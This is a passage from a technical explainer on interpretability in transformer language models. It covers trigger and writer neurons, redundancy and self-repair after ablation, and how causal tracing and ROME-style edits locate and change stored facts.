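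The difference comes from the dip in Swish below zero. Take a neuron whose write direction points the same way as r_in, and suppose the second factor is 2. If the gate's input is 3, Swish returns 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7, so the neuron adds more of what r_in detects. If the gate's input is −1, Swish returns −0.27 and the activation is about −0.54, so the neuron removes a little of it.

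In OLMo's early layers, most gates are slightly negative on most tokens, so the average over tokens reflects this weaker, reversed effect. When Oh and colleagues excluded contributions from tokens with negative gates, the two methods gave the same sign for 90–92% of neurons in every gated model they tested. Each description is therefore correct for a different state of the neuron. For tracing a chain through a strongly active neuron with an open gate, the weights are probably more reliable.

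The choice of method matters much less for plain neurons. In the 124M and 405M GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, the two methods gave the same sign for 96–99% of neurons.

### Depth and the chosen output

Neurons in early layers have more later neurons to activate. This alone would make triggers more common in early layers, and it partly explains the decline in query-only neurons in Yu and Ananiadou's rankings. In the census models, neurons in the last layers also had write directions about a third longer than neurons in the early layers did, which increases their direct effects.

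The distribution also depends on the target, meaning the output being studied. The census used the next-token logits as the target for every neuron, so the writers cluster near the end of the model. If the target were the activation of a neuron in layer 12, the writers would all be in layer 11 or earlier, and the logit couples in the last quarter would have no role. The toxicity probe in Gemma is a real case where changing the target changes which components matter.

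### The prompt

When a prompt activates a neuron less strongly, the neuron's direct contribution to a logit and its contribution to a later neuron's input both shrink in proportion. The researchers report that large pushes usually disappear at ordinary activations, while 99% of neurons keep the sign of their effect along their own read direction. These findings do not show that writers turn into triggers when they are less active, because they compare the size of one effect with the sign of another.

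The balance between triggering and writing can change with how close later neurons are to their thresholds. The gap between the top two tokens also matters, because a push of 0.3 can change the model's choice when the gap is 0.2 but not when it is 4.

Attention heads can also affect the same token differently in different contexts. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They made slight random changes to a head's weights and looked at which changes made a token more likely. The head seems to support a token if changes that damage the model overall also make that token less likely, and to suppress it if they make it more likely. The same token could appear supported or suppressed, depending on the text before it. Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between this measure and prediction and suppression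 neurons, which other researchers had defined by direct effects on logits.

### Training

The sign of the relation between a neuron's read and write directions appears early in training. Oh and colleagues examined public checkpoints of five GPT-2 small models trained with different seeds. In a typical layer, the read and write directions of most core neurons were opposed after about 200 steps and stayed opposed, though the relation then had only 1% of its final strength. Across the whole layer, the relation took about 20,000 steps to reach half its final strength.

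This happened only when the training text had some order. In small models trained on shuffled tokens, the core neurons stayed close to zero. Keeping the order within groups of four tokens produced more than half the normal effect, and groups of 32 produced all of it. Short-range patterns in language therefore seem to cause the effect, although the researchers don't know which patterns or why they favour opposed neurons.

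The researchers also shuffled the write directions among the neurons of each layer partway through training, then resumed training. Each neuron's write direction moved back towards the one paired with the same read direction in the unshuffled model, while the read directions hardly changed to suit their new write directions. The loss recovered almost completely for all but the shuffle done latest in training, even though the write directions had returned only partway. So training tends to match what a neuron writes to what it reads, but a model can perform about as well with a different pairing.

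The tokens a neuron promotes are much less stable. In the last layer of OLMo-1B, neuron 7749's top tokens were "iments" and "s" after 4 billion tokens of training, "Does" and "Did" after 41 billion, and "Have" and "Find" at the end. Among the core neurons that Oh and colleagues followed, the tokens a neuron promoted when the core first formed had nothing in common with those it promoted at the end of training.

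Some gated neurons also change how they behave on ordinary text during training. In the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers, the share of neurons whose gates were negative on average rose from 18% to 84%. As it rose, it became harder to predict these neurons' average effect from their weights.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that universal neurons became more common as training continued, particularly in deeper layers. Neurons that became universal usually stayed universal between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. They kept responding to the same inputs as their counterparts, but what they wrote may have changed. Oh and colleagues ran their census only on finished models, so it doesn't show how many neurons changed from triggers to writers during training.

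### Neurons that play both roles

The core neurons in the 405M models both write to the logits and trigger later components. Oh and colleagues found that the median core neuron's total effect on the next token's logit was less than a tenth of its direct effect. If such a neuron directly raises the logit by 1.0, later layers lower it by more than 0.9 in response. For the neurons that push the logit most strongly, the total effect was about three quarters of the direct effect. Many of these neurons are close to the output, where fewer layers remain to respond.

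The indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. In three smaller models with eight layers each, the researchers measured the combined effect of each layer's 16 core neurons on the correct token. In 8 of the 24 layers, the direct and total effects had opposite signs, so measuring only the direct effect would have given the wrong answer about whether those neurons helped or hurt the correct token.

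A neuron can also promote the same output in both roles. The layer 19 neuron from the "3+5=" example in Llama-7B promotes the answer directly and apparently also through a later neuron, so removing it would remove both its own contribution and part of the later neuron's.

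## Redundant and compensating chains

Ablating a component can understate its contribution in the intact model, because another component may have the same effect or a later one may compensate for its removal. In a chain, adding up the effects of separate ablations overstates the total contribution, because it counts the same contribution more than once, as in the earlier worked example.

### Chain, overlap and compensation

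In a pure chain, removing the first neuron disables the second. Suppose neuron B raises the target logit by 1.5 but is active only because of neuron A, which has no direct effect on the logit. Removing A, B or both lowers the logit by 1.5.

When two components overlap, either one is enough on its own. Suppose A and B both keep a ReLU neuron C switched off. C's other inputs sum to 1.0, A and B each subtract 1.0, and C lowers the target logit by 1.5 per unit of activation. Removing only A or only B raises C's input from −1.0 to 0, so C stays off. Removing both gives C an activation of 1.0, which lowers the logit by 1.5.

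Compensation requires a later component, B, that behaves differently once an earlier component, A, is removed. Suppose A directly raises the logit by 1.5 and also keeps B inactive. Without A, B becomes active and raises the logit by 1.2, so the logit falls by only 0.3. B is then a backup for A. With the same direct effect from A, the logit can also fall by only 0.3 if A activates B in the intact model and B lowers the logit by 1.2, because removing A also removes B's negative contribution. Researchers call this lowering of the logit by B erasure.

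| Case | Fall in logit without A | Fall without B | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Compensation by a backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Compensation by reduced erasure | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.3 |

In both cases of compensation, A has a direct effect of +1.5, an indirect effect of −1.2 and a total effect of +0.3, so we can't tell from these effects whether B was inactive in the intact model or was lowering the logit.

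Overlap makes triggers especially hard to find. The logit lens can still detect a redundant writer, because the writer has a direct effect on the logit. In the example, A and B write nothing to the logit, and ablating either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, so their direct, indirect and total effects are all zero. An experimenter can detect their role only by measuring their contributions to C's input.

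*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. According to the paper, noising (inserting altered activations into a normal run) can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they are likely to miss redundant components.

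### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first noticed compensation of this kind in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested the model on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, so the model should finish with the other. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the last position. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

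Path patching after the ablation revealed other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers, while the others attended to the names in different ways. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

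Backups also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete, so *Interpretability in the Wild* used a stricter test than the completeness score described earlier. The test removes the same heads from the proposed circuit and the full model, then compares the correct name's lead in each. The leads stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or a whole group of similar heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the leads differ by 3.09, compared with an original lead of 3.56. The 26-head circuit must therefore leave out something the model can use when those heads are missing.

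### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation across all layers of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt left out the end of a statement, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements to reduce noise. After each replacement, they recalculated every later layer's direct effect on the token that had originally ranked first.

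In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several later MLP layers also responded by erasing less.

Across all the prompts, later layers responded more strongly when the ablated attention layer had a larger direct effect. The relation was closest at layer 23, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it repaired. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a direct contribution of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

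The kind of compensation changed with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response. For ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than before. The most predictable compensation was therefore reduced erasure rather than another layer replacing the lost computation.

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would reward robustness much as dropout does, but they did not test this.

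### Self-repair after removing a single head

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. This is a less drastic change than removing a whole layer and a broader test than using factual prompts. For the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

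When heads in later layers were ablated one at a time, the components after them restored part of the lost contribution on average, for many heads and in several families of models. The amount restored varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. A head's average total effect can therefore be near zero even when its effects on individual tokens are large, some positive and some negative.

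Part of the repair came from normalization. If no later head or MLP responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔD

where σ and σ′ are the final divisor before and after the ablation, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 12, ΔD is −0.5, and the ratio of the divisors is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.27. A 2% change in the divisor has repaired nearly half the loss.

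The divisor usually shrinks because components often write in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream vector, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when the head's activation was replaced with one from another text, on 99% when it was replaced with an average, and on all of them when it was set to zero.

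Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalization, but the figure is rough. They calculated it as a share of each head's direct effect, not of the total repair, and limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%. Counting negative values as zero raises the average, so noise alone could produce a positive result. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists.

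Single neurons accounted for some of the rest. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most after a head was removed had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the top neuron of the 11,008 in its layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Picking the largest of so many responses makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, because many smaller changes cancel each other out.

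There was also no fixed set of erasure neurons. For the Pythia head, among the tokens where the last layer repaired most, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of them, so a neuron that compensates on one prompt may do nothing on another.

The reason models repair themselves is unclear. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, that many components reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. Under this hypothesis, a head that can make a given correction does so only if earlier heads have not. As evidence, they found heads that write less when their own output is added to their input. However, they had the impression that previous-token and induction heads were not repaired, which counts against the hypothesis.

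Those two kinds of head often act as triggers, so ablation may understate the effects of triggers less than those of writers. The evidence is thin, however. Their definition of self-repair is based on direct effects, so it could miss a component that compensates for a lost trigger by activating the same later neurons.

### Does a backup switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that stays off until another component fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't distinguish this from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. Removing only part of the earlier component's write can distinguish them. Suppose the earlier component, A, subtracts from the input of a backup whose threshold is 0 and whose other inputs sum to 1.0. If A subtracts 1.0, removing half of A's write gives the backup an activation of 0.5. If A subtracts 2.0, removing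 half only brings the backup to its threshold, so it stays off. Removing all of A's write gives the backup an activation of 1.0 in both cases.

The paper also argues that the usual way of studying self-repair becomes less reliable further from the output, which would explain why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers. Earlier layers may also contain compensating components that this method misses.

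*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten "retrieval heads" from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup response grew as more heads were removed. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens the model is already predicting, had progressively weaker effects and had almost stopped suppressing by the tenth removal.

A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' direct contributions only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed less, so they seem to respond directly to what the retrieval heads write. The backup heads, which had contributed more after full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. Their increase after full ablation must depend on other components between them and the retrieval heads, or on other changes that full ablation causes. Path patching only the direct link would have missed this compensation.

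### Cross-interaction

Comparing single and joint ablations gives a way to detect these arrangements without knowing the mechanism. Let F(A) and F(B) be the falls in the output when an experimenter ablates each component alone, and F(A,B) the fall when both are missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

xINT(A,B) = F(A,B) − F(A) − F(B)

The cross-interaction is also the amount by which A's effect changes once B is gone, and vice versa. As in the paired ablations described earlier, a negative value means each component matters less without the other, and a positive value means each matters more. In the table of cases, the cross-interaction is −1.5 for the chain, +1.5 for overlap and +1.2 for both kinds of compensation.

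The sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism. Reduced erasure gives a positive value even though A activates B, because the last step of that chain lowers the logit. In GPT-2 small, for example, two "negative name movers" lower the correct name's logit, and they depend on four earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. All eight pairings of an earlier head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Ablating one of the earlier heads, head 6 in layer 8, halves the negative effect of head 7 in layer 10, from 1.25 to 0.62.

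Vaidvanathan and colleagues also retested the backup name movers. Three of the four that most resemble the original name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the originals were working, so on this measure they are ordinary contributors. Others did change:

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect after ablating name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Backup, layer 10, head 2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
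| Backup, layer 11, head 2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Negative name mover, layer 10, head 7 | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The negative name mover changed by 1.52, more than all eight backup heads combined (about 1.06). As at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, the largest response came from a component that stopped suppressing the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* chose the backup heads by their direct effects after the ablation, whereas these figures are total effects, so the two studies measured slightly different things.

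A group of heads can switch from helping to hurting when other heads are ablated. Ablating all the heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the lead less (by 3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (by 4.75).

### The greater-than circuit and its early MLPs

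These examples mostly involve attention heads, but the greater-than task provides an example made of MLP layers. In this task, GPT-2 small has to favour end years after the starting year. Hanna and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit for the task backwards from the logits.

The last four MLPs (8 to 11) perform most of the computation at the final token. They can't access earlier tokens directly, so seven attention heads copy the starting year to that position. MLP 8 takes input mainly from six of these heads. MLP 9 takes input from MLP 8 and the seventh head, MLP 10 from MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 11 from MLPs 8 to 10. When only these paths received the real starting year and all others received the year 01, the probability of valid endings still exceeded that of invalid ones by 72.7 percentage points, compared with 81.7 in the normal model. With the inputs swapped, the difference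 was −36.6 points.

The heads in turn depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, all acting at the position of the starting year's last two digits. Path patching suggested that these MLPs form a chain in which each relies on all the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. MLP 0 seems to read mostly from the token embeddings. A circuit that included these early components kept a probability difference of 71.5 points.

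Hanna and colleagues did not ablate the early MLPs in combination. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did so on 1,000 prompts, replacing each ablated MLP's output with its average over prompts with the starting year 01. They measured the average logit of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. Removing MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, and about a fifth of that drop (0.216) is in excess of the sum of the separate effects. With MLP 2 already removed, removing MLP 1 therefore lowered the difference by 0.590 instead of 0.374.

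A pure chain would give every linked pair a negative cross-interaction. The results agree with the 2023 account for some pairs but not for all:

| MLP layers | Linked in the 2023 account? | Cross-interaction, average activation | Cross-interaction, activation from one 01 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Yes | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | Yes | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | Yes | −0.361 | −0.394 |
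| 1 and 2 | No | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | +0.134 | +0.087 |

MLP 0 still looks like the start of the chain, since each of the next three layers matters less without it. MLPs 1 and 2 are better described as partly overlapping, since each matters more without the other. This effect is compatible with the missing link that Hanna and colleagues reported, but we could not have predicted it from the missing link alone.

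MLP 3 may still depend on MLP 2 even though their cross-interaction is positive, because two layers can partly overlap in what they do while one also depends on the other. The cross-interaction combines both effects, and here the overlap seems to outweigh the dependence. For MLPs 1 and 3, overlap and dependence may nearly cancel, or the link may be weak.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe MLP 2 as partly compensating for MLPs 1 and 3. MLP 2 comes before MLP 3, so it can't respond to the loss of MLP 3. Compensation between those two would have to mean that they overlap or that MLP 3 responds to the loss of MLP 2. The joint ablation doesn't show whether MLP 2's output changes when MLP 1 is missing, though one could check this. It also doesn't identify the neurons involved. Because it replaced each layer's output at every token, some of the overlap may lie outside the positions where Hanna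 and colleagues found the early chain.

### When a small effect is weak evidence

The value that replaces an ablated component's output affects both what the ablation removes and how later components respond. *Interpretability in the Wild* avoided zeroing because it gave noisy results, and instead used averages over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name was repeated, so the heads that carry it might have seemed unimportant.

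In the greater-than task, every cross-interaction kept its sign with either replacement value, which makes the result more credible. But both replacements came from prompts with the year 01, and a later layer may respond differently to a wrong year than to no year at all.

Zeroing a component can make its effect appear to have the wrong sign. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer, where only the final normalization could respond. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose even though the head's direct effect was positive. They suggest freezing the normalization divisor, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the divisor shows more clearly how later neurons respond, but it hides the effects of components that act through normalization, such as entropy neurons.

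Partial self-repair often doesn't stop a circuit search from finding the important components. Rushing and Nanda argue that the search only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. If a component's direct effect is 3.0, it will still stand out after later layers have restored 70% of the loss. This argument doesn't apply to overlap, where the total effect can be exactly zero, or to borderline components whose losses the model repairs to different degrees.

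Ablating components in pairs would catch simple overlap, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of MLP layers, 10,296 pairs of heads, and about 680 million pairs of neurons. Testing pairs may also miss overlap among larger groups. If three neurons can each keep a harmful neuron switched off, removing any one or two of them has no effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a joint ablation is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more of the ablated components.

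*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups for a known circuit without testing every pair of components. It removes the main circuit found by a standard search, then looks for components that were weak in the intact model but became important after the removal. The method depends on that initial search, which may miss both members of an overlapping pair if it scores components one at a time. Ablating a whole group, as Wang did with a community of 30 heads, can expose redundancy within the group but not backups outside it.

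A large joint effect doesn't prove redundancy. In the two-name task, GPT-2 small performed well when the researchers removed any one MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. Those layers' contributions may overlap, or each may be small enough that the model can lose it and still get the answer right. Telling these apart requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects.

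A near-zero effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a component has no role if the component has a large direct effect, if its effects vary widely between prompts, or if it contributes much to the input of an important later neuron. The evidence is stronger if the effect stays small on individual prompts, with more than one replacement value, and after the experimenter also removes the components most likely to perform the same function.

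## What trigger neurons mean for locating and editing stored facts

In the chain that Yu and Ananiadou proposed for "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", one neuron responds to the surname, an attention neuron carries the information to the last token, and a late neuron promotes "basketball". Any of these neurons could reasonably count as the place where the model stores this fact. Changing any one of them might change the answer, but the side effects would probably differ.

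### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to find the neurons behind single facts. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. For prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ____", they scored every MLP neuron at the blank.

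They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, multiplying its normal activation by the average slope of the correct answer's probability over 20 steps between zero and that activation. With enough steps, this score approaches the neuron's total effect under zero ablation, so it can be high for triggers as well as writers. They computed it only at the blank, so it misses neurons that respond to "Ireland" at that word's own position.

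Many high-scoring neurons might reflect the wording of a prompt rather than the fact, so the researchers worded the prompt for each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most versions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

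Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. Subtracting the old answer's embedding from each neuron's write direction and adding eight times the new answer's embedding made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

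This edit assumes that every knowledge neuron promotes the answer directly. If some of them matter because they activate later neurons, those later neurons may still promote the old answer after the edit. That could be one reason the edit failed in most cases, although it was also crude and changed only about four neurons.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts at every token instead of only where the model gives the answer. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

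1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state and see how much of the answer's probability returns.

On 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

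Meng and colleagues use the term "indirect effects" for what causal tracing measures. In the terms used here, these are total effects measured by denoising. But unless the prompt ends with the subject, the MLP layers that causal tracing finds at the subject's last token have no direct effect on the answer, so they must act as triggers.

In a further experiment, the researchers restored an early state at the subject token but froze the outputs of later MLPs at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. This suggests that the early states mattered because middle MLP layers at the same token responded to them.

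To test whether these MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues developed an edit called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the matrix W of a layer's write directions as a memory that returns an output vector for each pattern of activations. Let k be the activations of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts, and let v be the output the researchers want instead of Wk. The edit is

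W′ = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

The matrix C records how activations vary together in ordinary text, which helps limit changes for other inputs. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

For example, suppose the layer has two neurons with activations 2 and 1 for the subject, and C is the identity matrix. If D is the desired change in output, ROME adds 0.4D to the first neuron's write direction and 0.2D to the second's. The subject's output then changes by 2 × 0.4D + 1 × 0.2D = D. For another subject with activations 0 and 1, the output changes by only 0.2D. ROME doesn't change the read directions, so the subject still activates the same neurons, but they now write a different output.

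Meng and colleagues use gradient descent to find v, an output that makes the whole model predict the new answer without much changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Since v only has to make later layers produce the new answer, it doesn't have to resemble that answer in the logit lens. This makes ROME a trigger edit, even though it changes write directions.

They tested the edit on Counterfact, the collection of factual statements used in the Hydra effect study, which they had compiled for this purpose. The table gives three of their measures for GPT-2 XL:

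| Edit | New answer beats old one | Same, on reworded prompts | Old answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME optimizes its output vector against the rest of the model and can change every neuron in a layer, while the knowledge-neuron edit adds a fixed vector to a few neurons. Because the methods differ in these ways, the large gap between their results doesn't show that triggers are better places to edit than writers.

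The editing method ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Edits at later tokens generalized poorly or affected other subjects. Editing late attention modules made the model repeat the new answer without applying it more widely.

### How the model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then studied how information gets from the subject to the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They examined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 Counterfact prompts that it answered correctly.

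Blocking attention from the last token to the subject over several neighbouring layers at a time lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation, such as "is owned by", before information about the subject.

To see what the subject token contains by then, they applied the logit lens to it and took the top 50 tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the shared tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLPs thus add many of the subject's attributes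 to the subject token, whether or not they are needed to complete the prompt.

Attention then extracts the requested attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's update at the last token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers earlier, less enriched versions of the subject token, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

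Part of a fact can be in attention weights rather than in MLP neurons. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the attribute. The heads also do more than copy a finished answer, since the right attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject token's own list before extraction.

The token lists have the usual weaknesses of the logit lens, but the blocking experiments support the same order of events without depending on it.

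### What each method locates

The methods give different answers about where a fact is stored partly because they examine different positions and measure different effects:

| Method | Where researchers apply it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | MLP neurons at the blank | Writers, and triggers at the same position |
| Causal tracing | Layers at every token, with a noisy subject | At the subject, triggers that can restore the answer |
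| Blocking attention | Links from the last token to earlier ones | Steps that carry information between tokens |
| Value score | Neurons that write at the last token | Writers |
| Query score | Neurons in layers before chosen writers | Possible triggers of those writers |

Each of these methods finds at most part of the fact, because the answer may depend on several components together. For example, a subject neuron may provide information about a whole group of athletes, an attention head may select their sport, and a late neuron may promote "basketball" in response to many different inputs.

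The combination of components involved in recall also differs between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT-type models, but facts are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-type models. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that the networks involved usually extend over many layers, and that causal tracing and integrated gradients often have low precision.

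### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6 and at eight other layers from 1 to 28, and recorded how far each edit raised the false answer's probability towards 100%.

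Edits did not generally work better in layers with a larger tracing effect for the fact, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

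These figures need care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on reworded prompts or effects on similar subjects, and when they used another dataset, GPT-2 XL or a different localization method.

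They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest task, they trained the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject, as it is when tracing restores a state. Tracing results predicted editing success best on this task, but still explained only about 3% of the variance beyond the choice of layer.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, many layers could store a fact, even though only some do. The residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what the others write. Second, tracing shows which states carry the information in the original model, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer.

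Wang and Veitch (2025) extended this argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given set of locations, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They concluded that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that edits can change stored knowledge at many different locations in a model.

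Causal tracing helped identify the subject's last token as a good position for edits, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, but it did not predict the best layer for editing a particular fact. The best layer may depend more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer, and that existing methods for choosing layers fail to find it. The paper proposes using gradients to estimate each layer's effect on editing, instead of first locating the fact.

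### Whether a chain account predicts this

Meng and colleagues had conjectured a year earlier that any middle MLP layer could store a fact equally well, because the outputs of these layers add up before attention copies the sum. If so, where a fact is stored should hardly affect where an edit works, at least among the middle layers. They didn't draw that conclusion, and instead presented the match between average tracing effects and the layers where ROME worked best as support for their account.

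A chain account predicts that an MLP edit at the subject token in the last layer should fail unless the prompt ends with the subject, because no later attention head can carry the change to the last position. ROME did much worse at this layer, as predicted. However, this prediction follows from the architecture alone, so it would hold under any account of how facts are stored.

The success at layer 25 of GPT-J is harder to explain. Only three attention layers come after it, but Geva and colleagues found that the important information usually leaves the subject token in the middle and upper layers. Attention heads in the last few layers may normally carry part of the fact from the subject token. *ACE* ranks GPT-J's last two attention layers among those that contribute most to every kind of fact it tested, although that doesn't show that they attend to the subject. The edit might also create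 a route that the model doesn't normally use.

A ROME edit could succeed whether or not it affects the components that store the fact, because ROME optimizes its vector taking all the later layers into account. For example, if the original chain of neurons still adds 3.0 to the old answer's logit after the edited layer, the optimization can find a vector that makes later components add more than 3.0 to the new answer's logit.

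The chain account is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, but it mostly explains them after the fact. It didn't predict that tracing would be nearly uninformative about individual facts. To test the account, researchers would need to use the chain to choose which components to edit, then predict a result that is harder to produce than a new answer to the same prompt.

### Editing fact lookup instead of answer extraction

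In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods that measure only effects on the output favour components that extract and format the answer. Editing those components may leave the old fact in the subject token's representation, where another prompt could still retrieve it. They therefore expected edits to the earlier "fact lookup" MLPs, which enrich that representation but don't write directly to the output, to be more robust.

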